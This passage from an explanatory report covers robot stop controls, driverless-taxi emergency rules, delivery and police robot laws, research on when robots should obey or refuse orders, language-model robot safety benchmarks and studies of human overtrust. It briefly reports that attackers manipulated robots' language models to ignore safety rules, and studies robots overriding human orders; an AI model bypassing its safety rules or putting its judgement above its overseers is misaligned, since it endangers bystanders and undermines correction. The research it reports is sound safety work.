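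Staff training matters more in a case from Cupertino, California. A video that spread in March shows a dancing humanoid in a Haidilao hot pot restaurant knocking plates and chopsticks off a table while staff try to restrain it. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) reports that an employee told the Mercury News someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance. ThePrint reports that the company told NBC News the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and had been closer to the table than usual at a guest's request.

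eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* says that the three employees didn't seem to know how to switch the robot off, or perhaps that it had a switch at all. Joanna Stern, NBC's technology analyst, said it had to have one. TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn’t go rogue* blames the design instead, for lacking an obvious red button and a reliable way to refuse to dance so close to diners. For the waiters, it made little difference whether the switch was missing or merely unknown to them. They had to grab a moving machine.

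The restaurant's account also makes the training problem worse, because if the robot was working normally, no fault alarm would have warned the staff. Its more vigorous dance was apparently harder to stop than to start. Someone had changed the robot's mode and someone had moved it, and both changes should have required a trained employee.

The OECD's log of AI incidents groups the Cupertino case with one in Texas, under the title *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026). An AI system wrote the description, so the entry is useful for finding such cases but adds little evidence of its own. In early September, the Hungarian news site Index reported that a humanoid robot had attacked someone in a Russian shop and that it took three people to hold it down (Somogyi, *Elszabadult az üzletben*, 2026). The word "attacked" describes how the incident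 looked and needn't imply any intention. Specialists do no better at controlling a flailing robot, as the collapse at the World Robot Conference showed. Venue staff therefore need a stop control they can use from a few steps away, and practice in using it.

On the evening of 12 March, a G1 robot followed a 70-year-old woman along a street in Macau. Its 50-year-old owner was steering it remotely for a promotion, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Un robot saisi pour harcèlement sexuel présumé contre une adolescente à Cologne* (2026). The woman had no way of knowing whether someone was controlling the robot, or who. Police led it away and later returned it to its owner with a warning.

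In Cologne on 10 October, a humanoid robot allegedly touched a 16-year-old girl indecently while its owner, also 16, and a 19-year-old companion livestreamed the scene. Police found the robot in a car boot and seized it. CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* reports that investigators wanted to know whether someone had steered the robot, programmed its movements in advance or let it act on its own. One of those involved said online that the robot had bumped into a woman by accident, but longer videos appear to contradict him.

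Police in Cologne were investigating a sexually motivated insult rather than sexual harassment, because harassment under German law generally requires physical contact between people. Nobody had been charged as of mid-October. A stop button might have helped the woman in Macau if she had dared to approach the robot, but in Cologne it could at best have ended an assault that had already begun. A visible registration number and a record of the commands sent to the robot would have been more useful to the police in both cities.

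### How officials stop or move a driverless taxi

Driverless taxis are also robots, and for several years cities have dealt with ones that stop in the wrong place. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority reported unplanned stops that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours. During a power cut in December 2025, taxis run by Waymo, the largest operator in California, stopped on the roads because the traffic lights were out.

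California's answer is a set of powers for police, firefighters and other emergency officials. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules that the state's vehicle authority adopted on 28 April. Suppose a driverless taxi stops in front of a burning house:

1. A firefighter calls the company through the car's two-way voice link. Someone has to respond within 30 seconds.
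2. The firefighter tells the company to move the car or keep it still. A remote operator must be able to immobilise it.
3. If that doesn't work, the firefighter can use the manual override and move the car.
4. The local emergency authority sends the company an electronic message that closes off the area. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, and no others may enter.

Inside Global Tech reports that the company must also support emergency services' training and give them a plan that explains how to get the car off the road. These emergency provisions have applied since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when a car breaks a traffic rule.

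The same regulations let the authority reduce a company's fleet, keep it out of certain areas or bad weather, or require a human driver on board. Previously, the authority could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it did so to just two companies. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) compares these measures to a voluntary agreement in August 2023, under which the robotaxi company Cruise halved its fleet after its cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine.

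Starting in July 2028, a California law, SB 1246, will fine robotaxi companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes and require technicians to be stationed locally to deal with incidents (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The bill's sponsor, State Senator Dave Cortese, explained the underlying worry by asking, "If you don't have a driver in the car, where is the nearest human?" (CBS News, *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*). Half an hour is far too long for an ambulance to wait, so the fine can only back up the duties that require a faster response.

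Texas is moving in the same direction. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that new regulations would require driverless fleets to have a licence and an emergency response plan. No national equivalent exists yet. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in July to create one, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

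Only officials have these powers. Passers-by have no stop button, which is reasonable because a car halted in a traffic lane endangers others, and a stranger who could stop it at will could trap the passenger inside. Activists still managed to immobilise driverless cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

### Rules for pavement delivery robots

A delivery robot on the pavement carries no passenger and rarely blocks a lane of traffic, so the case for giving bystanders a stop control is much stronger than it is for a self-driving car, but few places require one. Virginia passed the first American state law on these robots in 2017. The law requires each robot to have a plate with the owner's name, contact details and an identification number, and brakes that can bring it to a controlled stop. A pedestrian can therefore find out whom to complain to, but may have no way to stop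 the robot.

Pennsylvania's permissive 2020 law lets delivery robots weigh up to 550 pounds (250 kg) without their cargo and travel at up to 12 miles an hour in pedestrian areas. Some people in the state have opposed the robots. *Rogue bot* (WJG, 2026) mentions a protest against them by a professor in Philadelphia.

Japan's rules protect bystanders more. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has allowed remotely operated delivery robots on pavements at no more than 6 km/h, and only if they have an emergency stop device. The operator must notify the local public safety commission beforehand. At equal weight, a robot at Pennsylvania's speed limit has about ten times the kinetic energy of one at Japan's, so the Japanese robot is easier to stop and less dangerous if nobody stops it. The lower limit makes deliveries slower, but that seems acceptable on a crowded pavement.

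### Police and security robots

Police have a reason to keep a robot's stop control away from the public. A suspect should not be able to switch off a robot that is examining a possible bomb or looking for an armed man. An officer who can see the robot or its camera feed should hold the control.

This reason doesn't apply to a robot on routine patrol in a shopping centre or station. Bystanders should be able to stop it as easily as any other machine of its size. If a thief stopped it, it could still film him and call a guard. In September 2023, New York's police began a trial of a K5 security robot in the Times Square subway station, with an officer accompanying it. The officer could deal with anything the robot did wrong, but needing an officer meant that the robot saved no labour. The city ended the trial within months.

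Written policies mostly concern what police may do with their robots. A 2021 California law, AB 481, requires police to get their elected governing body's approval for a public policy on certain equipment, including remotely piloted ground vehicles. The policy must cover authorised uses, training and complaints, and the police must report on the equipment every year. The law doesn't require the policy to explain how a bystander could stop a robot.

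In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a policy that would have let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances. After protests, the board reversed itself a week later. If the policy had not had to be written down and put to a vote, residents might have learned of it only after a robot had killed someone.

### What a public body should have in place

Together, these rules and proposals suggest seven things, all requiring some resources, that a hospital, school or city should arrange before it uses a robot among the public.

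The first requirement is that people can identify the robot's operator. The robot should display an identification number, the responsible department and a phone number that someone answers whenever the robot is running. Staffing the phone line around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or between four and five full-time employees, so a small library would have to share the service with other institutions or run its robot only during opening hours. Displaying the department is better than displaying an employee's name, because angry callers may harass the employee.

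The stop control should be visible and usable by anyone, and the robot should confirm aloud that it is stopping. The main objection is that people might stop the robot as a prank. An institution can learn how often this happens by trying the robot for a few weeks, which is a better guide than Washington's fear of pranksters stopping its escalators.

Everyone who works near the robot, including cleaners and temporary staff, needs to practise stopping it. In a hospital with 400 such employees, 15 minutes each takes 100 hours in total, and new staff will need training too. Training can also become a way to shift blame. Perez discusses the "liability sponge", a frontline worker who absorbs the blame for a machine she doesn't really control. The institution should therefore promise not to punish anyone for stopping the robot in good faith, even if the stop proves unnecessary. As a precedent, California's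 refinery rules guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds.

A restart procedure should require someone to look at the robot and its surroundings. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet before anyone had looked under the car. A check takes time, and a robot that has stopped in a fire exit may have to be moved before anyone can complete one. Staff should be able to push or wheel it aside without restarting its software.

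Alan Winfield, a robotics researcher, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist, proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and the relevant internal states of the control software, so that investigators could work out why the robot acted as it did. The investigators in Cologne might have answered their question within hours if they had had such a record, provided that it also stored commands from outside and the owner couldn't delete them.

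Recording a robot's joint movements takes little storage. Three 4-byte values for each of 30 joints, recorded 100 times a second, add up to 36 kilobytes a second, or about 3 gigabytes a day. Privacy is a bigger problem, because a useful record also includes video of patients and passers-by. The robot could overwrite its video every few minutes and keep only the footage from around a stop, a collision or a fall. Even if the record shows investigators exactly what the robot did, it may not explain a decision made inside a large neural network.

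Incident reports should go to someone outside the institution. California's new reports on stuck driverless cars are a good model. They include how many minutes each car was stuck, what the company tried before sending a driver, whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle and whether several cars failed at once. Before, the state learned of many of these stops from social media and the news. A drawback is that careful institutions will report more incidents and look more dangerous than careless ones. Outsiders also need the original recordings. California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the October crash but paused it before the car dragged a pedestrian.

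The last item is a human alternative. A patient who is afraid of the robot should be able to ask for a porter, and a pupil shouldn't have to talk to a machine to get help. This is expensive, since the institution may have bought the robot to employ fewer people. But it needs the same people when a robot breaks down, and a power cut or a faulty update can stop every robot in the building at once. If a hospital no longer has enough porters to carry its medicines for a day, it can't safely switch its robots off.

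## When a robot should follow, question or refuse an instruction

Most instructions people give a robot don't involve stopping it. For example, a nurse might send it to another ward with clean sheets, or a six-year-old might ask it for the bread knife. Deference concerns how the robot responds to such instructions, while non-resistance concerns only what it does when someone stops it. A robot can therefore refuse to bring the child the knife and still halt at once when the child presses its stop button.

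### Refusing the act and accepting the stop

Both halves of this rule make the robot do less, although they can look inconsistent because the robot relies on its own judgement about the knife but not about whether it should keep running. A fault in its judgement can therefore make it useless but can't keep it running after someone tells it to stop. If it wrongly refuses to fetch the knife, someone has to fetch it themselves. Wrongly resisting a stop would be worse, because the robot would keep moving among people who may have seen a danger that it missed.

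The rule is harder to apply when stopping would itself cause harm. Suppose a bookcase has fallen on a man and a robot is holding it off his chest. If someone says "stop", the robot should stay still and keep holding the bookcase, because that is the safe state. "Let go" is an instruction to do something, so the robot may refuse it. If someone cuts the power, the software can't respond, and the bookcase will fall unless the manufacturer has fitted brakes that lock the arms.

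Stopping the robot can also give someone what it has just refused them. If the boy presses the button while the robot is carrying the knife to his mother, he may be able to pull the knife from its motionless hand. The robot should therefore raise the knife out of his reach as it halts, which it would do even if nobody were waiting for the knife.

The rule has the worst consequences when stopping the robot causes the harm, as with the inhaler. It requires even a robot giving chest compressions to stop when someone tells it to.

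### Five conditions for accepting an instruction

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an instruction has to meet before a robot accepts it. Here is how the boy's request for the bread knife fares:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it? It has fetched cutlery before, so it does.
2. Capacity: is it physically able to? Its hand can grip the handle, and nothing is broken.
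3. Priority and timing: can it do it right now? If it is helping his grandfather down a step, the knife has to wait.
4. Social role and obligation: does the speaker's role oblige it to obey? The boy may ask for simple things while an adult is nearby, and a knife is not one of them.
5. Permissibility: would it break a moral or social rule? A six-year-old could cut himself badly, so it would.

If his father asks for the knife, the request passes the fourth test. It also passes the fifth if the father is standing at the chopping board, but fails it if he asks the robot to give the knife to his son and then leaves the room.

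Briggs and Scheutz wrote the last two conditions as a logical rule. The robot adopts a goal if somebody's role obliges it to and nothing permits it not to. They distinguish supervisors, whose ordinary instructions bind the robot, from administrators, who can also give instructions reserved for their role. An action counts as unsafe if it could harm anyone, including the robot. Taken literally, that rules out carrying a cup of hot tea, so a household robot would also have to judge how likely and how serious the harm is.

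In a demonstration of the system, a Nao, a small humanoid robot, stood facing an edge. When a person told it to walk forward, it refused because its sonar detected no ground ahead. When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted this as an exception to its safety rule and walked when told to again.

The promise was good enough there because only the robot was at risk. The boy can also promise to be careful with the knife, but a person could be hurt. At home, an assurance should count only if it comes from the person at risk or someone responsible for them, and the robot can check it, for example by seeing that the father is standing beside his son.

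The demonstrations also covered an obstacle and a speaker without authority. They show that the mechanism works in scenes its developers designed. Briggs and Scheutz wrote the explanations for each type of refusal by hand and had not yet tested the system with users.

### When an obedient robot does worse

Someone with every right to give an order can still give a bad one. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, asked when a robot does better by acting on what a person wants than on what she says. In the off-switch game, the person only allows or blocks the robot's plan. Here she gives an order in every round, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The autonomy advantage is what she gains on average from the robot's choice:

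Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)],

where R measures how good an action is for her. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero. A robot that correctly estimates her wishes from all her orders so far cannot do worse on average, because obeying is one of the options it compares. It does better in the long run unless she always orders what is best for her. To do better, it has to disobey sometimes, and eventually it follows only the orders that are right. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can gain, though it also learns more slowly because her orders reveal less about her wishes.

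The proof needs several assumptions:

- The person and the robot want the same thing, namely what is good for her.
- She knows what that is, but sometimes orders something else, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.
- The robot learns only from her orders.
- Each round is independent, so today's action doesn't change tomorrow's choices.
- The robot's model includes everything she cares about.

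The last assumption matters most in a home. Take a woman who asks for tea with milk on four mornings out of five and for black tea on the fifth. She may always want milk and sometimes misspeak, or she may mean what she says because milk upsets her stomach on some mornings.

| How often she gets the right tea | She sometimes misspeaks | Milk sometimes upsets her |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does as she says | 80% | 100% |
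| The robot always brings milk | 100% | 80% |

An old woman may give the same orders whether she has an upset stomach or is getting her words wrong. A robot whose model doesn't include the possibility of an upset stomach would assume she was getting her words wrong and confidently bring her the milk.

Milli and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that the person might care about. When the robot's model left out some of these features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. It is therefore safer for a robot's model to include irrelevant features than to leave out relevant ones.

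How a robot learns a person's preferences also affects how often it obeys her. One method is to pick the preferences that make her orders most likely. A robot using this method follows her first order at least as often as any other robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences. Its actions also stay the same if the developers misjudge how error-prone she is, which isn't true of a robot using the theoretically best method.

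Milli and colleagues also tested a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, the robot works out what the person would have to want for it to make sense, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action given those wants. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow but should err on the side of obedience for now.

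Their model doesn't let the robot ask her what she wants, which is the obvious solution. By asking "With milk, as usual?", the robot would get the tea right in both cases, and it would need to ask one question every five mornings. A robot should ask when an instruction is unusual or ambiguous and a mistake would matter, but if it asked about every cup, she would soon stop using it to make tea.

### Whether a care robot may disobey an older person

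Milli and colleagues consider only whether a person gets what is good for her, not whether she decides it for herself. In their model, the robot eventually disobeys most often when a person makes the most mistakes. That would worry many people who might live with such a robot.

In *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) asked 122 people in 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, Britain and France to discuss a story about Marie, who is 78, lives alone and has leg ulcers that heal better if she moves around. Her robot suggests walks to the window and reminds her to take her antibiotics and put her leg up. She is afraid of falling, so she ignores the walks and has the robot fetch her water, although the nurse would like her to walk to the kitchen and let the robot carry the drink back. She tells the nurse that she is moving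 more. The groups discussed how far the robot might go to change her behaviour, including whether it could refuse to fetch the water.

| Group | Who should decide | Exceptions | Main worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people (55) | the user, even if others disapprove | someone who has agreed to have the robot should cooperate with it | nagging; going without water |
| Relatives and other informal carers (30) | the user | people with cognitive impairments | risks to the user; older people's stubbornness |
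| Professional carers (37) | the user | people with cognitive impairments; for some, safety | resentment; a robot that does too much and weakens the user's abilities |

Most of the older people insisted on having control over the robot, and a French participant said that "if they say 'no' it should be 'no'". Yet some also compared the robot to a doctor they had asked for advice, and saw no point in getting a robot and then ignoring it. Some informal carers would have given an unused robot to someone else. All three groups found reminders useful if the robot gave them at a suitable time, and one Dutch participant did not want them during a thrilling film.

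The results are good evidence of what people value but weaker evidence of how they would react to a real refusal, because participants were discussing a story. Women made up 79% of the participants. The study also excluded older people with cognitive decline, so the people whom carers in both groups would have given less say could not object.

The professional carers had reason to worry about Marie's independence, since she may lose the strength to fetch water herself if the robot always does it for her. But withholding water to make her walk could do her more immediate harm than relying on the robot, because it puts her at risk of dehydration. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to bring her the water.

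If an adult asks for a drink and understands the risk to herself, the robot should warn her and then bring it. Marie can agree beforehand to have the robot invite her to walk at eleven and at four, and she can cancel that agreement at any time. The robot may also offer to carry the cup if she comes along. It should refuse requests that would put someone else at risk, such as leaving a hot pan within her grandson's reach.

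Dementia complicates this, but the robot shouldn't diagnose it from a few odd requests. People who know her should list the instructions the robot won't accept from her, such as turning on the gas, and leave all other decisions to her. They should review the list with her as far as she can take part.

### Opposite instructions from two people

A robot that defers to everyone in a household needs a rule for when they disagree. One entry to a 2021 design competition based its rule on who owns which objects. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) explains that the organisers built a virtual home for a robot that fetches things. A police officer lives there with her teenage daughter, a baby and a dog, and the daughter's boyfriend is often around. The house contains alcohol, confidential papers and the mother's handgun.

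Under the entry's first rule, only the owner of an object may have the robot deliver it, though she may send it to anyone in the house. Four more rules restrict deliveries:

- The robot makes no delivery that would cause a hazard.
- It delivers no alcohol while the mother is out.
- The recipient has to know how to handle the object.
- Nobody whom the object could harm may be near the person asking for it.

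The robot therefore brings the boyfriend a drink only if the mother orders it for him, and it won't take chocolate to the baby for the daughter while the dog is in the room.

Ownership works well as a guide for the mother's papers. It is less useful for a carton of milk that belongs to everyone, and it could cause harm if the daughter needed her mother's first-aid kit for the baby. The entry also treats the robot as an extension of the mother, so it settles most disputes in her favor. It was the only complete submission from the seven teams that attempted the challenge. Eleven judges assessed it, but no family has used it at home.

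Ownership of objects also can't settle whom a robot should help first. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is guiding Alice and her small child to a toilet when Bob, an elderly man, asks the way to the pharmacy. Alice and Bob have each used an app to rank, from 1 to 5, how much priority various kinds of people should get. The robot adds up the ranks that apply to each request.

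| | Alice: small child, urgent | Bob: elderly |
|---|---|---|
| By Alice's ranking | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 |
| By Bob's ranking | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 |

The robot then runs a negotiation between Alice's and Bob's profiles. It first presents Bob's age as a reason to Alice's profile, where it scores 2 points against 7 for her own request, so the offer fails. Next it presents Alice's child as a reason to Bob's profile. That alone scores 5 points against 4 for his request, so the offer succeeds and Alice keeps the robot. The robot doesn't tell either of them about the other's circumstances, and it deletes Bob's data after the negotiation. If neither side accepts, a built-in rule such as first come, first served decides who gets the robot, and a recognised emergency overrides everything.

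Reichert and colleagues tested the system on a simulated wheeled robot with ten fictional users. They paired each user with every other, in both roles, which made 90 cases. In all 90, the outcome matched the one the researchers had worked out by hand, and decisions took one to two seconds. The test shows that the software applies the rankings correctly, but because the users were fictional, it can't show whether real people would accept the results.

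Adding up the ranks also produces odd results. Alice gives people with health conditions her highest rank, 5, but a sick man with no other claim would still lose to a parent in a hurry, whose ranks total 7. The framework relies largely on people being honest about their circumstances, although it can verify some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass.

People at home can usually talk to each other, so the robot needn't negotiate for them. If the carer tells it to lift the father out of bed and he says no, it should leave him where he is, because lifting him would mean moving his body against his will. If she tells it to bring his tablets and he objects, it can put them on the table, since he remains free not to take them. When two people with equal authority disagree over something harmless, such as the curtains, the robot should leave things as they are, mention the disagreement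 and let them settle it. A stop command from either person takes priority over any instruction, as in the household table above.

### Language models and harmful instructions

All these rules assume that a robot can recognise which instructions are harmful. In 2009, roboticists explained why they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into robots, which would require them to obey people unless someone would get hurt. The laws, they said, "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) recalls the remark because language models now allow developers to give a robot a "constitution", a set of rules in plain English, and software can suggest improvements to it. But a model that can read a rule may still fail to apply it, and attackers have got commercial robots to ignore their safety rules by manipulating the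 language models that control them.

A robot can also fail by obeying too readily or by treating people unequally. Hundt and colleagues showed in an earlier study that a robotics algorithm recognised Black people in pictures as "human" less often than people of other races. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) extends this work to language models and everyday tasks. It tests for direct discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of a characteristic such as race or disability, in how close a robot comes to people, which facial expressions it shows them and how it handles rescue and help at home. It also tests whether models act safely when the context makes a request dangerous. It concludes that robots driven by these models risk discriminating, acting violently and breaking the law, and it calls for routine and comprehensive risk assessments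 before they work among people.

Unequal treatment by a robot is harder to detect than violence. If a robot keeps a little further away from one visitor than from another, neither is likely to notice, because each sees only how it behaves towards them. Developers have to test for this by running the same task many times and changing only the description of the person.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognise physical danger. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls this semantic safety, which means respecting the many commonsense limits that apply where people live. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on hospital injury reports and industrial safety rules. One part uses written descriptions of injuries, another uses instructions about a particular robot's limits, such as how much force it may use,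 and a third uses videos of situations becoming dangerous. AI models generated the scenes from real reports, so the accidents are realistic, but the settings may be tidier than real kitchens.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for regulating robots in use, summarizes another team's test in which all the leading models tested broke the limits at least 30% of the time when they had to consider a robot's body, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, and newer models have since replaced all three. But a failure rate near 30% would be far too high for a robot whose only protection was its own understanding of the rules.

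Google released a newer planning model for robots, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on 30 July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and restarted it automatically once the area was clear. An automatic restart is acceptable after a sensor triggers the stop, but not after a person presses the emergency button. The model's estimates of critical moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. At 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late would pour almost 50 millilitres too much.

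A further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, came with the release. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, explains that it measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The first two behaviours are close to Briggs and Scheutz's conditions of permissibility and capacity, and asking for help is an addition. But Google built both the model and the test, so independent researchers still need to confirm the progress.

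The same movement can be harmless or terrible depending on the situation, and better models won't change that. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of tilting a kettle, which is the same motion whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. He argues for safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter. A robot should still refuse harmful instructions, but its makers should assume that it will sometimes accept one, so they should limit its speed and force.

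### How to word a refusal

A robot can be right to refuse a request and still word the refusal badly. In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Wen and Williams tested whether the sharpness of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request. They showed videos to 60 Americans recruited online, of whom 58 passed an attention check. In the videos, the talking robot Pepper teaches two students to play Battleship. One leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks Pepper either for a hint on how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money.

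Pepper refuses either mildly, with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?"), or sharply, with a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). It responds to the request for a hint in the same two ways. Every participant saw all four combinations and rated the harshness of each reply from 0 to 100, where 50 meant just right.

The clearest result was that people thought the robot was too harsh when it rebuked someone for wanting a hint. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured this conclusion by about 89,000 to 1. This was also the only combination of request and response that clearly made people like the robot less. People found the mild question about the wallet too polite and perhaps not harsh enough, though the evidence on harshness was weak, at under 3 to 1, and the question did not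 make them like the robot less. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of mildness.

The experiment used one robot and two requests, and participants watched on a screen, so it can't show how a family would feel after a month of refusals. The participants also found Pepper too polite and too direct before it had refused anything. Still, the advice suits a home, where most bad requests come from carelessness or curiosity. A robot can reasonably answer an odd instruction with "Are you sure?", as long as it doesn't comply merely because the person says yes. It shouldn't ask this when someone has told it to stop, because the delay would be unacceptable.

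A robot should also give its real reason for refusing. Jackson and colleagues point out that a robot that claims it can't do something may seem to approve of the request. If it tells the six-year-old that it can't find the bread knife, he may go and look in the drawer himself. It would do better to tell him that the knife is too sharp for him and that his father can cut the bread.

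## When trust in a robot is justified

Much of what a robot does at home is hard to check. A father with early dementia can't tell whether it has put the right tablets in his cup, and his daughter can't see from her office whether it has turned off the hob, so both have to decide how far to trust it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something a person does. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) quotes a common definition of trust in automation: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. People rely on a robot when they leave a task to it and would suffer if it failed. Trustworthiness is the property of a robot that makes trust in it well placed, according to *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025). It depends mostly on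 reliability, but a robot that folds laundry perfectly is not trustworthy if a stranger is secretly watching through its cameras.

A person can rely on a robot without trusting it. Suppose a man can't get out of his chair alone and no carer comes on Sundays. The robot twisted his arm last week, but he still lets it lift him because he would otherwise sit there until Monday. He keeps his free hand near the stop button. His daughter, who has seen only a smooth demonstration, trusts the robot but doesn't rely on it. Researchers can therefore misjudge trust if they measure it by whether people obey a robot.

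People can also trust a robot too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of chat assistants, notes that relying too little can do as much harm as relying too much. A man may fall if he walks to the bathroom alone because he doesn't trust a robot that would have steadied him.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the robot succeeds at a given task in a given place. Success at a similar task can be a poor guide. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moved a bottle of tea to the fridge door in one of five attempts, although it had managed a similar task in four of five. Five attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate reliably, since a robot that succeeds half the time in the long run will succeed in at least four of five attempts about 19% of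 the time.

Trust in a robot is justified if there is good evidence that it succeeds at the task often enough, given how bad a failure would be. A 95% success rate may be fine for handling towels but is far too low for handling medication.

### What a 99% success rate means at home

Rachman and colleagues calculated that a robot with a 99% success rate would make 100 mistakes a day. In a home, most of these would be harmless, such as a crooked fold in a towel. To estimate the danger, a family would have to count only the risky actions.

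Suppose a robot does a task 40 times a day and gets it right 99% of the time. It would average 0.4 errors a day, or 146 a year, with at least one error on about every third day. At 99.9%, it would make about 15 errors a year, and at 99.99%, one or two.

How many of the 146 errors a person could catch depends on the type of error. The table assumes that a careful adult watching the robot catches 90% of the slow, visible errors, none of the fast ones, and half of the hidden ones.

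| Kind of error | Example | Risky actions a day | Errors a year | Errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and visible | carrying a pan towards a child | 20 | 73 | 7 |
| Fast | letting a glass slip | 12 | 44 | 44 |
| Hidden | putting the wrong tablet in a cup | 8 | 29 | 15 |
| Total | | 40 | 146 | 66 |

These numbers are invented, but fast errors would be a problem whatever the numbers were. A glass falls from a table to the floor in about 0.4 seconds, before anyone can react and press a button, so plastic cups help where supervision doesn't. For hidden errors, someone has to check the result, for example by comparing the tablets with the label.

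People also tend to supervise a robot less as they come to trust it. If the adult watches half as much and catches half as many errors, 106 errors a year go uncaught instead of 66. So a household could have more accidents after its robot becomes slightly more reliable, if the family stops watching it as a result.

### Following a robot in a staged fire

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led volunteers to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in two circles. While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The volunteers came out to find the robot lit up and pointing to an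 exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies, Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports 42 volunteers, most of them students, and quotes Robinette as saying they all followed the robot, however badly it had performed before. Other accounts are more precise. Booth and colleagues report that all 26 people they count followed it, and Robinette told R&D World that three of the 42 left by the marked exit. The other 16 probably took part in variants in which the robot failed more obviously. In one, an experimenter told participants that the robot had broken down. In another, the robot directed them during the alarm to a dark room blocked by furniture, and some still went.

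The volunteers had some reason to follow the robot. A machine that gets lost on the way to a meeting room might still know where the fire exits are, and several people said the illuminated sign had made it seem legitimate. Volunteers at a university could also assume that nobody would lead them into a real fire. But they knew nothing about the robot's exit, and they could have left through the door they had come in by, which they knew led outside.

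People seem more careful about following robots in virtual emergencies than in physical ones. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation in which 75% of participants followed a robot that offered to lead them all the way out. The share was 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and under 12% if both happened. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests that feeling in real danger may increase overtrust, perhaps because frightened people are glad to hand over responsibility.

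A later physical experiment, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), exposed 112 unsuspecting people to a smoke alarm. About 95% followed a robot to a distant and less familiar exit. This is strong evidence that people follow robots during an alarm, but not that they disregard a robot's earlier mistakes.

### Letting a robot into a dormitory

In March 2016, Booth and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories and had it ask passers-by to let it through. A hidden operator steered it and received live video and sound. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery for Robot Grub, a company the researchers had made up. The 108 participants arrived alone or in groups.

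| What the robot asked for | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
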